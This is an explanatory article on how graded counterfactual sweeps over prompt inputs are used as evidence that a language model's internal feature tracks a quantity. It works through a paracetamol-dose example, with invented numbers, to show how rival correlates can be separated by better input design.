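# Graded counterfactual sweeps as evidence that an internal feature tracks a quantity

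## What is a graded counterfactual sweep?

A graded counterfactual sweep tests what an internal part of a neural network responds to. The researcher builds a series of inputs that differ in one quantity, runs the network on each, and plots that part's response against the quantity. Researchers use the method on language models, which generate text, and on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to act in games and simulated worlds.

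*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to correspond to emotion concepts such as "afraid" and "calm". They wanted to check that these patterns track what a message means and not just surface features such as frightening words. They used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X from safe doses to dangerous ones. (Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol, and a large overdose can kill.) Only the number changes, and the sentence contains no frightening words at any dose, but someone who knows a little medicine would recognize the dangerous doses as an emergency.

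The sentence with its slot is a template, and each value of X is a level. The rest of the method is deciding what to read inside the network and where.

### Reading one number out of a network

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model). Activations are all the numbers the network computes along the way for a given input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds its output to the running list instead of replacing it. This running list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step roughly as

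new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

where h is the residual stream at one token position, attention carries information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. At any depth, then, the residual stream holds the sum of everything that earlier layers have written to it, which makes it a convenient place to look.

A neuron is a single unit inside the MLP, and its activation is one number. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers often look at directions instead. A direction φ is a list of numbers with as many entries as h. Two common measures of how far h points along φ are the projection and the cosine similarity. The projection φᵀh multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The cosine similarity divides the projection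 by the Euclidean lengths of h and φ, so it always falls between −1 and 1. If h = (3, 4) and φ = (1, 0), the projection is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling h to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. The two measures can therefore change differently along a sweep when the overall size of the activations changes, so it matters which one a curve shows.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the painkiller sweep on three open models in *From Stories to Features*. To find a direction for a concept, they had a language model write 1,000 stories expressing the concept and 1,000 expressing its opposite, then averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly subtracted the average across many emotions from the average for one emotion.

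Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of concepts to start from. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of learned directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

under pressure to keep most of the α at zero on any one input. Each dictionary entry is a candidate for a meaningful unit, and its α is the number to read. Some entries may be illusory, as Barez and colleagues caution, in the sense that they play no part in what the network does.

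The word "feature" can refer to a neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry, each of which yields one number per token. Researchers disagree about whether its definition should include what the feature means. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally matters to it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, treats a feature as a piece of geometry and leaves its meaning as an open empirical question. The second definition works better for sweeps because a sweep is part of the evidence about what a feature means, so the definition should not assume that meaning in advance.

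The features have to be read at or after the numeral that gives the dose, because information in a model of this type flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A reading at the word "took", before the numeral, would be identical at every dose. Sofroniew and colleagues read their features at the colon after "Assistant", which follows the whole message and is the last token before the model's reply. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

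### The definition

Let b be a background, meaning everything in the input apart from the quantity of interest, and let q be a level of that quantity. Write x(b, q) for the input that the researcher constructs by putting level q into background b, and a(x) for the value of the feature on input x. With n backgrounds, the response curve is

r(q) = (1/n) × the sum of a(x(b, q)) over all backgrounds b

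or in words, the feature's average value at each level. In the painkiller case q is the dose, b is the sentence about back pain, and a(x) is the cosine or projection at the chosen token. With a single template n is 1 and the curve describes one sentence. Scherbakov and colleagues used one template per drug, with nine evenly spaced doses of Tylenol from 1,000 to 9,000 mg and fourteen unevenly spaced doses of ibuprofen from 100 to 19,200 mg. Adding backgrounds (a toothache, a child's fever, a message in another style) makes the curve say more about doses and less about one choice of words. It also brings a risk, because ten sentences in which the feature jumps abruptly, each at a different dose, can average into a gentle ramp that no single sentence produced.

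The sweep is "counterfactual" because each step shows what the feature's value would have been if the same message had named another dose. A researcher can find this out by running the message again with a different number, since a trained network with fixed weights gives essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text. A doctor can never do the same for a patient, who either took the tablets or did not. Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions into three kinds: whether A goes along with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. A sweep answers the last two about the input's effect on the feature. It doesn't show what the feature does to the output, because the researcher changes only the input and not the feature itself.

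Holding the rest fixed, as the definition requires, is an ideal. Sofroniew and colleagues describe their prompts as only nearly constant. Changing a number also changes its digits and sometimes the token count.

### Pairs of inputs and piles of real data

A simpler alternative is a two-way comparison, with one message at a safe dose and one at a lethal dose. If the feature is higher on the second, something about the change raised it. But two readings are not enough to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump, or from a curve that climbs and then falls partway back. The direction could also easily be due to chance, since any two unequal readings form a rising or falling sequence. Nine readings in random order would steadily rise or fall only about once in 181,000 tries (2 divided by 9 factorial), though a second variable that rises with the dose could still produce the same pattern.

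The other alternative is to collect real messages that mention painkillers, sort them into bins by dose, and average the feature within each bin. But people who report large doses write differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature's value does not depend on dose but is 0.02 on calm messages and 0.10 on frightened ones. If 10% of the low-dose messages are frightened, 50% of the middle ones and 90% of the high ones, the bin averages are 0.028, 0.060 and 0.092. They rise with dose only because the share of frightened messages does. A sweep that put each dose into the same messages would give a flat line.

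Suppose the feature's value is g(q) + u(b), where q is the quantity and b is the background. In a sweep, the same backgrounds appear at every level, so u cancels when we compare two levels, and the difference is exactly g(q₂) − g(q₁). In binned data, the difference also includes the average of u in the second bin minus its average in the first. This extra term can be positive or negative, so it can create a false slope, as above, or hide a real one.

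In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a text-to-speech model that corresponds to speaking rate. They used software to stretch and compress 500 recorded utterances without altering their pitch, which gave slow, normal and fast versions of the same words in the same voice. For comparison, they also sorted natural recordings into slow, neutral and fast bins for each speaker. The gap between slow and fast along the resulting direction was 1.85 with the constructed recordings and 0.31 with the natural ones. They attribute the smaller gap to the wording of the natural recordings, which differed from bin to bin. Some of the sixfold difference may also come from the range of speeds, since the software went as far as doubling the tempo and people reading aloud probably vary less than that.

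Constructed inputs have their own problems. Stretching audio can leave artefacts, and a direction learned from stretched audio might partly encode them. Verdini and colleagues raise this worry and answer it by pointing to the direction learned from natural recordings, which moved speaking rate the same way but more weakly. Constructed inputs can also be strange. Few people report taking 19,200 mg of ibuprofen for a sore back, and a network's response to a message unlike anything in its training data may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

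Vision scientists have argued for decades over this trade-off between natural and artificial stimuli. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* points out that natural images sharing one level of a variable, such as speed or depth, differ from one another far more than laboratory stimuli do. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, holds that artificial stimuli are the default for understanding how a system responds in general, while natural ones are a quicker way to find the stimuli that a finely tuned neuron responds to at all. It makes sense to treat language models the same way, using real text to find out what activates a feature and constructed text to test a guess about why.

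### Probing, steering and clamping

Three other techniques often appear beside a sweep. Probing means training a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict a variable from the activations. A probe for dose would look for weights w such that wᵀh comes out close to the number of milligrams. Success shows that the information is there to extract. (Usage is loose, and Scherbakov and colleagues call any projection onto a feature direction "probing", whether or not they trained it to predict anything.)

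In steering, the researcher adds a chosen multiple k of a direction φ to the activations while the network runs (h ← h + kφ) and observes the effect on the output. In a sweep, the researcher instead changes the input and measures the feature.

Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value whatever the input. For a direction of length 1, the rule is h ← h + (t − φᵀh)φ, where t is the target. If the feature is at 3, steering by 2 and clamping to 5 both bring it to 5. If it is at 6 on the next input, steering raises it to 8, while clamping lowers it to 5. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher overwrites one α and rebuilds the activations from the edited list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies features in the older model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes doing this while leaving unchanged the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to capture. In a sweep, the researcher can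 clamp the feature while raising the dose and check whether the reply still changes.

### Tuning curves and dose-response curves

Sensory neuroscientists used this design long before language model researchers did. In the classic case, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that many neurons in the primary visual cortex fire more or less strongly depending on the edge's position and orientation. Plotting average firing against orientation gives a tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define it as f(θ) = E[r|θ], the expected response r given the stimulus value θ, which has the same form as the response curve above. Neuroscientists average over repeats because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the same edge appears. Repeats add almost nothing when studying a network, so researchers average over backgrounds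 instead.

*How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) describes two common shapes of tuning curve, a single peak and a steady rise or fall. Tuning curves for orientation tend to have a peak. Quantities that vary from less to more, such as image contrast or loudness, are more likely to produce a steady rise or fall, and most of the quantities that people sweep in language models are of this kind. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider the tuning curve a useful first description of a neuron but warn against mistaking it for a mechanism.

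The two fields now share stimuli as well as ideas. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* trained artificial networks to imitate the visual neurons of individual mice. It then presented the same patterns to about 30,000 real neurons and their artificial counterparts, and compared their tuning.

Pharmacology supplied the other model, and its vocabulary: Scherbakov and colleagues call their version of the painkiller sweep a dose-response check. A drug's effect generally rises with dose and then levels off, and the usual description, given in *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems*, is the Hill equation

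E = Emax × Cᵐ / (EC50ᵐ + Cᵐ)

where C is the concentration, Emax the largest possible effect, EC50 the concentration that produces half of it, and m the steepness. Pharmacologists were already disputing which theory explained such curves when Alfred J. Clark published his influential handbook in 1937, as *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* recounts.

The analogy is weaker than the shared name suggests. Pharmacologists know what substance they are giving, but the painkiller sweep changes several things at once. The network receives a sentence, and the 9,000 mg version differs from the 1,000 mg version in how much paracetamol it reports, how dangerous the situation is and which digits it contains.

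### What would a smooth curve show?

Suppose r(q) rises smoothly at every step from the lowest dose to the highest. The researcher can safely conclude that naming a higher dose raises the feature in these templates, at this token and layer. Papers usually also claim that the feature encodes the dose or the danger, and perhaps that the network relies on it when composing a reply. The claim about reliance is a claim about the effects of changing the feature, and Joshi and colleagues insist that such claims need evidence from interventions on the feature. The claim about encoding goes beyond what the curve measures, but the curve is some evidence for it. How strong that evidence is depends on what else changed with the dose.

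## Why does a smooth response not settle what a feature encodes?

Researchers make at least four different claims when they write that a feature encodes a quantity. In the painkiller sweep, from weakest to strongest, they are:

- The feature responds to the edit. Naming another dose changes its value.
- It carries information about the dose. Someone who saw only the feature's value could guess the dose better than chance.
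- It is selective for the dose. It follows the dose itself and not the danger, or anything else that changes along with the dose.
- The model uses it as a stand-in for the dose. The reply depends on the feature's value, so when that value is wrong the model is wrong about the dose.

A smooth response curve proves that the feature responds to the sweep, and usually shows that it carries some information about the quantity. It doesn't establish that the feature responds selectively to that quantity or that the model uses the information, although many readers will take "encodes" to include both.

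Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers word a claim more strongly than its evidence allows. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had language models, with some human checking, grade each claim's wording and the method behind it on a three-step scale of association, intervention and counterfactual. "Activates on" counts as a claim about association, "causally affects" as a claim about intervention, and "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims. The wording ranked higher than the method in 53.5% of the claims they could score, or 47.0% under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases. They attribute this mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Still, someone who reads only the abstract of such a paper could easily believe the stronger claim.

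### Information is easy to come by

Philosophers often start from information when explaining representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

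Harding's measure of information is Shannon's mutual information. For a dose Q and a feature value A it is

I(Q; A) = H(Q) − H(Q | A)

where H(Q) is the uncertainty about the dose before anyone looks at the feature and H(Q | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With five equally likely doses, H(Q) is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a single template, a feature with a different value at every dose removes all of that uncertainty. A feature with one value for the three lowest doses and another for the two highest provides only 0.97 bits.

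A feature can respond smoothly to a quantity and still carry little information about it across ordinary messages. Suppose again that the feature's value is g(q) + u(b), where q is the dose and b is the background. Let g rise by 0.04 from the lowest dose to the highest, while u differs by as much as 0.30 from one message to the next. The differences in u cancel in the response curve, so the curve is still smooth. But someone who sees only a value of 0.20 from one message learns almost nothing about the dose, because the message's wording affects the value far more than the dose does. A researcher who wants to claim that the feature carries information about the dose should therefore compare the rise along the curve with the spread between backgrounds.

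The larger difficulty is that a feature carries information about everything correlated with what it responds to. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, give the example of animals that flee from a dark shape looming overhead. Some of their neurons respond to looming, meaning a dark patch that grows. Yet researchers who study such animals widely assume that these neurons represent something dangerous, and a growing dark patch is not itself dangerous. The neurons' correlation with looming can't show whether they represent the growing patch or something dangerous.

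For this reason, Baker and his co-authors count correlation as only the first of four criteria for representation. The activity must also have a causal effect on behaviour. It must be the only activity with that role, so that blocking it blocks the behaviour. Finally, there must be a purpose that determines which cases count as errors. In *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022) cut the list to three, with correlation still first.

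Selectivity, which means responding to one thing and not to others, is easy to confuse with exclusivity, which means being the only route to a behavior. Two groups of neurons could both be selective for predators, but if each can trigger an escape on its own, neither has an exclusive role. A feature could also be the only route from the message to an alarmed reply and still respond to danger, large numbers and rare words alike. *Mechanistic Validity*, a framework for judging claims about circuits in neural networks, lists "graded response" and "selectivity" as separate criteria, and treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest kind of support.

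### Five doses and four rivals

Suppose five messages are identical except for the dose of paracetamol: 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 mg. At least four other things change with the dose. The danger to the sender grows. The number itself gets larger, as it would if it counted steps instead of milligrams. The numeral becomes rarer in writing about painkillers. The dose also moves further from a usual one, assuming that is a single 500 mg tablet.

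The table illustrates these rival explanations with numbers. The danger scores are made up, and so are the frequencies used to calculate rarity (800, 400, 100, 40 and 5 occurrences per million words). Rarity in bits is log₂(1/frequency). The other two columns are calculated by arithmetic.

| Dose (mg) | Danger (0 to 100) | Size of the numeral (log₂) | Rarity of the numeral (bits) | Departure from 500 mg |
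|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 3,500 |
| 8,000 | 90 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 7,500 |

A common summary of such a sweep is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of levels and d is the difference between a level's rank by dose and its rank by feature value. It equals 1 when the feature rises at every step and −1 when it falls at every step. Every column in the table rises at every step, so a feature that read any one of them and ignored the dose would score exactly 1.

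The same holds for any correlate c(q) that always rises with the quantity q. Suppose the feature reads only c, so that its activation is a = f(c(q)) for some increasing function f. If q₁ < q₂, then c(q₁) < c(q₂), and so f(c(q₁)) < f(c(q₂)). The feature puts the levels in the same order as the quantity does, and ρ is 1. If one of c and f is increasing and the other is decreasing, ρ is −1. In both cases the feature depends on q only through c.

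Other statistics have the same problem. Each dose in the table corresponds to exactly one danger score and vice versa, so any feature has the same mutual information with the dose as with the danger. Adding levels makes chance a less plausible explanation, but if all four rivals rose throughout, they would fit just as well as before. The shape of the curve can't always separate them either. Departure from 500 mg is the dose minus 500, so its curve has the same shape as the dose's.

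The feature may encode a mixture of these variables. Any sum of the five columns (dose, danger, size, rarity and departure) with positive weights also rises at every step, so every such sum is a rival explanation of the smooth response.

The claim being tested determines which variable is the quantity and which are the correlates. Sofroniew and colleagues were studying emotion features, so for them danger is the quantity and the number of milligrams is one of its correlates. A researcher looking for a feature that does arithmetic on doses would reverse these roles, even if the response curve were the same.

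Harding points out that when researchers use pairs of inputs to study a property, they assume the inputs differ only in that property. She thinks such pairs are readily available only in toy linguistic settings, such as a sentence that changes from "he" to "she", and doubts that researchers can always build them elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about labels. If the honest texts in a test set also happen to be formal, a feature that separates them from the rest could encode honesty or formality, so they apply a label to the feature together with the set of contrasts that produced the label. On that view, a researcher would report that a feature tracks dose across these five messages, and would need other contrasts before claiming that it tracks dose in general.

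### Why control over the dose is not enough

Controlling the dose does not settle what a feature encodes, even though a sweep gives the researcher more control than a randomised trial does. Medical researchers trust randomised trials because the experimenter decides who receives the drug, so treatment does not depend on the patient's habits or health. In a sweep, the same message also receives every dose in turn.

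Drawing the doses at random would break the links that run into the dose, such as the link between a sender's fright and the dose in real messages. But it would leave the dose linked to danger, size, rarity and departure, because these follow from writing "8,000" instead of "500", however the number was chosen.

We can write the feature's value as F(q, c₁, c₂, …), where each c is a correlate that itself depends on q. If the functions are smooth, the slope of the response curve is

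dr/dq = ∂F/∂q + (∂F/∂c₁)(dc₁/dq) + (∂F/∂c₂)(dc₂/dq) + …

The first term is the effect of the dose with every correlate held fixed, and each later term is an effect that passes through one correlate. The sweep measures only their sum. Suppose the feature rises by 0.02 per 1,000 mg. That rise could come entirely from the dose or entirely from the danger. Danger could also add 0.05 while rarity subtracts 0.03, with the dose itself contributing nothing. A feature is selective if the first term accounts for the whole slope.

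The researcher can't separate some rival quantities from the dose within this template. Because the usual dose is fixed at 500 mg, any change in the dose also changes its difference from 500 mg. Separating the two requires a different template, for instance one about a drug with a different usual dose.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways evidence can fall short of a claim. The method may be of too weak a kind, as when someone observes a correlation and reports a cause. Or it may be of the right kind but produce results that fit several explanations, which they call an identification gap. The painkiller sweep has an identification gap with respect to selectivity. Editing a prompt is a proper intervention, but we would expect the same result whether the feature tracks dose, danger or one of the other candidates.

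A similar problem arises in the philosophy of perception. When someone sees a flower, the flower causes a state in the brain, but so do the light that leaves it and the activity in the retina. *Situated Neural Representations* describes the problem this creates for theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. It is unclear why the state should represent the flower and not one of the nearer causes. In a language model, the nearest cause is the numeral. The reported dose can affect the network only through the tokens that report it, so evidence that changing the dose changes the feature is equally evidence that changing the numeral does.

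Harding allows that if two properties are so closely correlated in a model's training data that nobody can alter the information about one without altering the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. A model that had only seen large doses described as dangerous might represent dose and danger with a single direction. In ordinary text, the two don't always rise together, because a harmless amount of one drug can be a lethal amount of another, so a model trained on that text could at least learn to distinguish them.

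### The argument over gradients in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have disputed a similar inference since 1965, when the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out what to consider before calling an association causal. One consideration was a "biological gradient", meaning that the outcome becomes more common as exposure increases. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* gives the example of cancer deaths rising with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Hill favoured straight-line relationships and thought a more complicated curve would need a more complicated explanation. Others have asked only that the curve have the shape a substantive theory predicts, even if it does not always rise.

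GRADE, a system for rating the quality of medical evidence, upgrades evidence from non-randomised studies that find a dose-response gradient, on the grounds that confounding is then less likely. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, however, argues that confounding can easily produce a gradient. If people who drink more also live in more crowded homes, tuberculosis rates will rise with drinking even if crowding causes the whole increase. A real effect can also lack a gradient. Allergens may act only above a threshold, and researchers have found no dose-response relationship between inhaled corticosteroids and lung function in people with asthma, although the drugs presumably work.

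The statistician Paul Rosenbaum addressed this dispute by calculating how large an unmeasured difference between exposed and unexposed people would have to be to produce the observed result if the exposure did nothing. The larger that difference, the less sensitive the study is to hidden bias. In 2003 Rosenbaum showed that a dose-response relationship may or may not reduce this sensitivity, and that researchers can tell which from the data they already have. In *Design sensitivity in observational studies* (2004), he proposed a way to measure how much strategies such as looking for a dose-response relationship help distinguish causal effects from hidden biases.

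A gradient helps if heavily exposed people show a much larger effect and no plausible hidden variable differs enough among them to explain it, but not if the hidden variable increases in step with the exposure.

In the painkiller sweep, the correlates of dose, such as danger, increase with it because editing the dose also changes them. An epidemiologist can compare people who drink the same amount in crowded and uncrowded homes, but any two messages in the sweep with the same dose also have the same danger. No statistical adjustment can therefore separate the feature's response to dose from its response to danger. The sweep is much less vulnerable than an observational study to differences between the people who write the messages, but a gradient in the sweep is weaker evidence about which consequence of the edit the feature responds to.

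### What would count as an error?

If a model uses a feature as a stand-in for the dose, the feature can misrepresent the dose, just as a map can misrepresent a town. Baker and colleagues hold that no one can say when a system represents something without also being able to say when it misrepresents it. Information alone doesn't always allow for misrepresentation. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true, so information in his sense can never be false. Defining representation by cause raises the same problem. If a state represents whatever caused it, then when someone mistakes a horse for a cow in poor light, their state correctly represents a horse and doesn't count as a mistake.

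A message might report 8,000 micrograms of a drug, which is only 8 mg. The feature might be as high as it was for 8,000 mg, and the model might tell the sender to call an ambulance. The feature's value would be wrong if it represents the dose, but correct if it represents the size of the numeral, in which case the mistake comes later, when the model treats a large numeral as a large dose. The original sweep's five readings can't distinguish these interpretations, because every message uses milligrams and a larger numeral always means a larger dose.

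To decide which interpretation is right, Baker and his co-authors look for the component's purpose, and they describe two ways to find it. One is to ask what the component was selected for. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic sound, but pumping is their function because it is how past hearts led to present ones. The other is to ask how the component contributes to a goal that the whole system pursues in varied circumstances. Either can be hard to apply. Neuroscientists have recorded from the primary visual cortex for decades and still disagree about whether its activity serves to save energy through sparse codes, to recognise objects or to establish certainty.

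Harding avoids part of this difficulty by specifying the task and a measure of how well the model performs it. In her account, activations misrepresent a property if correcting them would improve the output in the way one would expect. She imagines the language model BERT wrongly classifying the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, which might happen because BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, and check whether BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable. For the message about micrograms, the equivalent test would be to lower the feature to its usual value for 8 mg and check whether the alarm goes away.

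*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of the criteria for representation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation. It also prefers a general account that isn't relative to a task, but doesn't consider this relativity a serious fault given Harding's practical aims. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds her misrepresentation criterion redundant for its own purposes.

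Someone who agrees with them still has a practical reason to look for errors. The message about micrograms would be informative under any definition of representation, because a dose feature should be low there and a numeral feature should be high. A claim that a feature stands for the dose is much easier to test once the researcher has said which readings would be mistakes.

### What a smooth curve does rule out

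A smooth curve does exclude many explanations. The topic, the tone, the name of the drug and any frightening words stay the same in all five messages, so they can't explain why the feature rises.

If the curve rises between two levels, the feature also can't depend only on a variable that stays the same between them. The numeral 500 has three digits and the other four have four, so a feature that only counted digits would have the same value at the top four doses, and its rank correlation with the dose would be 0.71. A feature that only registered whether the dose exceeded some limit would have two values and one jump. Digit count or a threshold could still contribute to the rise alongside something else. Averaging over templates can also hide jumps, so the evidence against these explanations is strongest when the curve rises at every step within each template.

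A steadily rising response is also evidence against variables that reverse direction as the dose increases. The first digits of the five numerals are 5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so a feature that rose with the first digit would have a rank correlation with dose of only 0.4. Departure from the usual dose remains a possible explanation here because the usual dose is assumed to be 500 mg. If it is 1,000 mg instead, the departures are 500, 0, 1,000, 3,000 and 7,000 mg, and a feature that followed them would dip at the second level and have a rank correlation of 0.9. A researcher who reports 0.9 as an almost perfect trend may therefore be looking at a feature that follows departure from the usual dose.

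Suppose a researcher initially gives a 16% chance to each of five hypotheses: that the feature tracks the dose, the danger, the size of the numeral, its rarity, or the departure from 500 mg. The remaining 20% goes to explanations that would almost never produce a steady rise. If the curve then rises at every step, those explanations fall to nearly zero, and each of the five hypotheses goes up to about 20%. The result supports the dose and danger hypotheses equally, so the odds between them will not change until the researcher finds messages in which either the dose or the danger changes without the other.

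## How should the inputs be built so that rival quantities come apart?

Five hundred milligrams of paracetamol is an ordinary dose for an adult but can kill a cat. The messages "I took 500 mg" and "I gave my cat 500 mg" therefore describe the same dose but very different dangers. The original painkiller sweep contains no pair like this. To separate a quantity from its rivals, a researcher needs whole series of such messages alongside that sweep.

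The table shows how three candidate variables behave in each of five series. A feature that tracked only one variable would follow that variable's column.

| Series | Dose | Danger | Size of the numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I took X mg of paracetamol", X from 500 to 8,000 | rises | rises | rises |
| 500 mg for a horse, an adult, a small child, a cat | constant | rises | constant |
| "I walked X steps", X from 500 to 8,000 | none | none | rises |
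| "I took 16,000 mg over the last X days", X from 2 to 32 | constant in total, falls per day | falls | rises |
| 4,000 mg written as "4,000 mg", "4 g" or "four grams" | constant | constant | changes |

### Crossing the dose with something else

In a factorial design, the researcher combines every level of one variable with every level of another. Five doses and four recipients make twenty messages and four response curves. The researcher varies the recipient's body, which also affects the danger, because danger can't be set independently of the dose. No wording makes 8,000 mg harmless to a cat. A feature that tracks only the dose would give four identical curves, while one that tracks danger would start high for the cat and stay low for the horse. A feature that tracks the size of the numeral would also give four identical curves, so changing the recipient can't distinguish it from one that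 tracks the dose.

Changing who takes the drug also changes the words in the prompt. If the feature is higher when a cat takes it, the feature may simply be responding to the word "cat". The prompt "I took 500 mg while my cat watched" tests this because it uses much the same words, but the person takes the drug. If the feature rises by 0.08 when the cat gets the drug and by 0.01 when the cat only watches, the word accounts for roughly 0.01 of the rise, and the remaining 0.07 depends on who swallowed the tablet.

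### Milligrams and steps

The messages about walking contain the same numerals, but there they don't indicate danger. Here are invented values of one feature, alongside the danger scores from the earlier example.

| Number | Danger of the dose | Feature, "X mg" | Feature, "X steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
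| 8,000 | 90 | 0.150 | 0.060 |

The steps curve rises as well as the milligram curve, even though the walker is in no danger, so the milligram curve alone is not good evidence of a danger feature. Let L = log₂(number/500), the number of doublings from 500, which runs from 0 to 4. The best-fitting straight line against L rises by 0.0315 per doubling for milligrams and by 0.0100 for steps. If the size of the numeral has the same effect in both messages, it contributes equally to both slopes, and the difference of 0.0215 must come from what the number means when it counts milligrams.

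If that meaning is danger, we can work out how much the feature rises per point of danger. The danger score climbs by 21.5 points per doubling on its own best-fitting line, so each point adds 0.0215/21.5 = 0.001. A regression on all ten readings gives the same answer. Setting danger to 0 for every walk and fitting

a = b₀ + b₁ × danger + b₂ × L

yields b₀ = 0.020, b₁ = 0.001 and b₂ = 0.010. Between 500 and 8,000 mg the feature rises by 0.129, of which danger contributes 0.089 and the numeral 0.040. A researcher who saw only the milligram curve and put all of it down to danger would overstate the effect of danger by 45%.

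A feature may be higher in any message about medicine, whatever the dose, and this can distort the fit. If the topic adds 0.05 to all five milligram readings, the two slopes don't change, but the regression now gives 0.0017 for danger and 0.0029 for the numeral. Only the messages about the drug have any danger in them, so the regression includes the topic's effect in the danger term. Adding a fourth term, which is 1 for messages about the drug and 0 for messages about walking, restores the right values.

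The comparison also doesn't rule out some rival quantities. Walking 8,000 steps in a day is ordinary, but 8,000 mg is an unusual amount of paracetamol, so the difference in slopes could reflect rarity or departure from the norm as easily as danger. Distinguishing among these requires further series, such as the one with four recipients.

### Making larger numbers mean less danger

In "I took 16,000 mg of paracetamol over the last X days", a larger X means a safer dose. With X at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the daily amounts are 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 mg. If danger depends only on the daily amount, the scores are the same as in the original sweep, but in reverse order.

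The same invented feature would now fall by 0.0115 per doubling, because danger subtracts 0.0215 and the numeral adds 0.0100. The average of the two series' slopes, (0.0315 − 0.0115)/2 = 0.0100, is the numeral's effect, and half their difference, 0.0215, is the effect of danger. If the numeral's effect were three times as large, the feature would rise in both series, by 0.0515 and 0.0085 per doubling, and a researcher who had run only the first would see no sign of a problem.

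Reversal also makes the regression more reliable. In the milligram series alone, danger and L correlate at r = 0.90. A regression can still separate them because danger curves upwards and L is straight, but the separation depends on the exact shape of the danger scores. The correlation also multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), about 5.4 here. Pooling the milligram and day series brings r to zero and the multiplier to 1.

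### The same dose in another form

A feature that tracks the dose should have about the same value for "4,000 mg", "4 g", "four grams" and "eight 500 mg tablets". The spread across these forms should be small compared with the rise across doses. If the four forms gave 0.090, 0.084, 0.081 and 0.093, the spread would be 0.012, much smaller than the rise of 0.129 along the dose curve. The tablets are the hardest case because the total dose isn't written in the message, so the model has to multiply. A feature in an early layer could fail on the tablets and still track doses that are written in the message.

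Changing the unit can show whether a feature tracks the amount or the numeral, but only if the heights of the curves are compared as well as their slopes. A sweep in grams (0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8) has as many doublings as the same sweep in milligrams, so a feature that tracks the numeral has the same slope in both. But the numerals in grams are a thousand times smaller, or about ten doublings, so at 0.010 per doubling the whole curve sits 0.10 lower. The letter "g" might also lower the curve. Comparing "8 km" with "8,000 m" in a message about a walk would show how much the change of unit does by itself. Translation can cause similar problems, since German writes four thousand as 4.000, which looks like four to an English reader.

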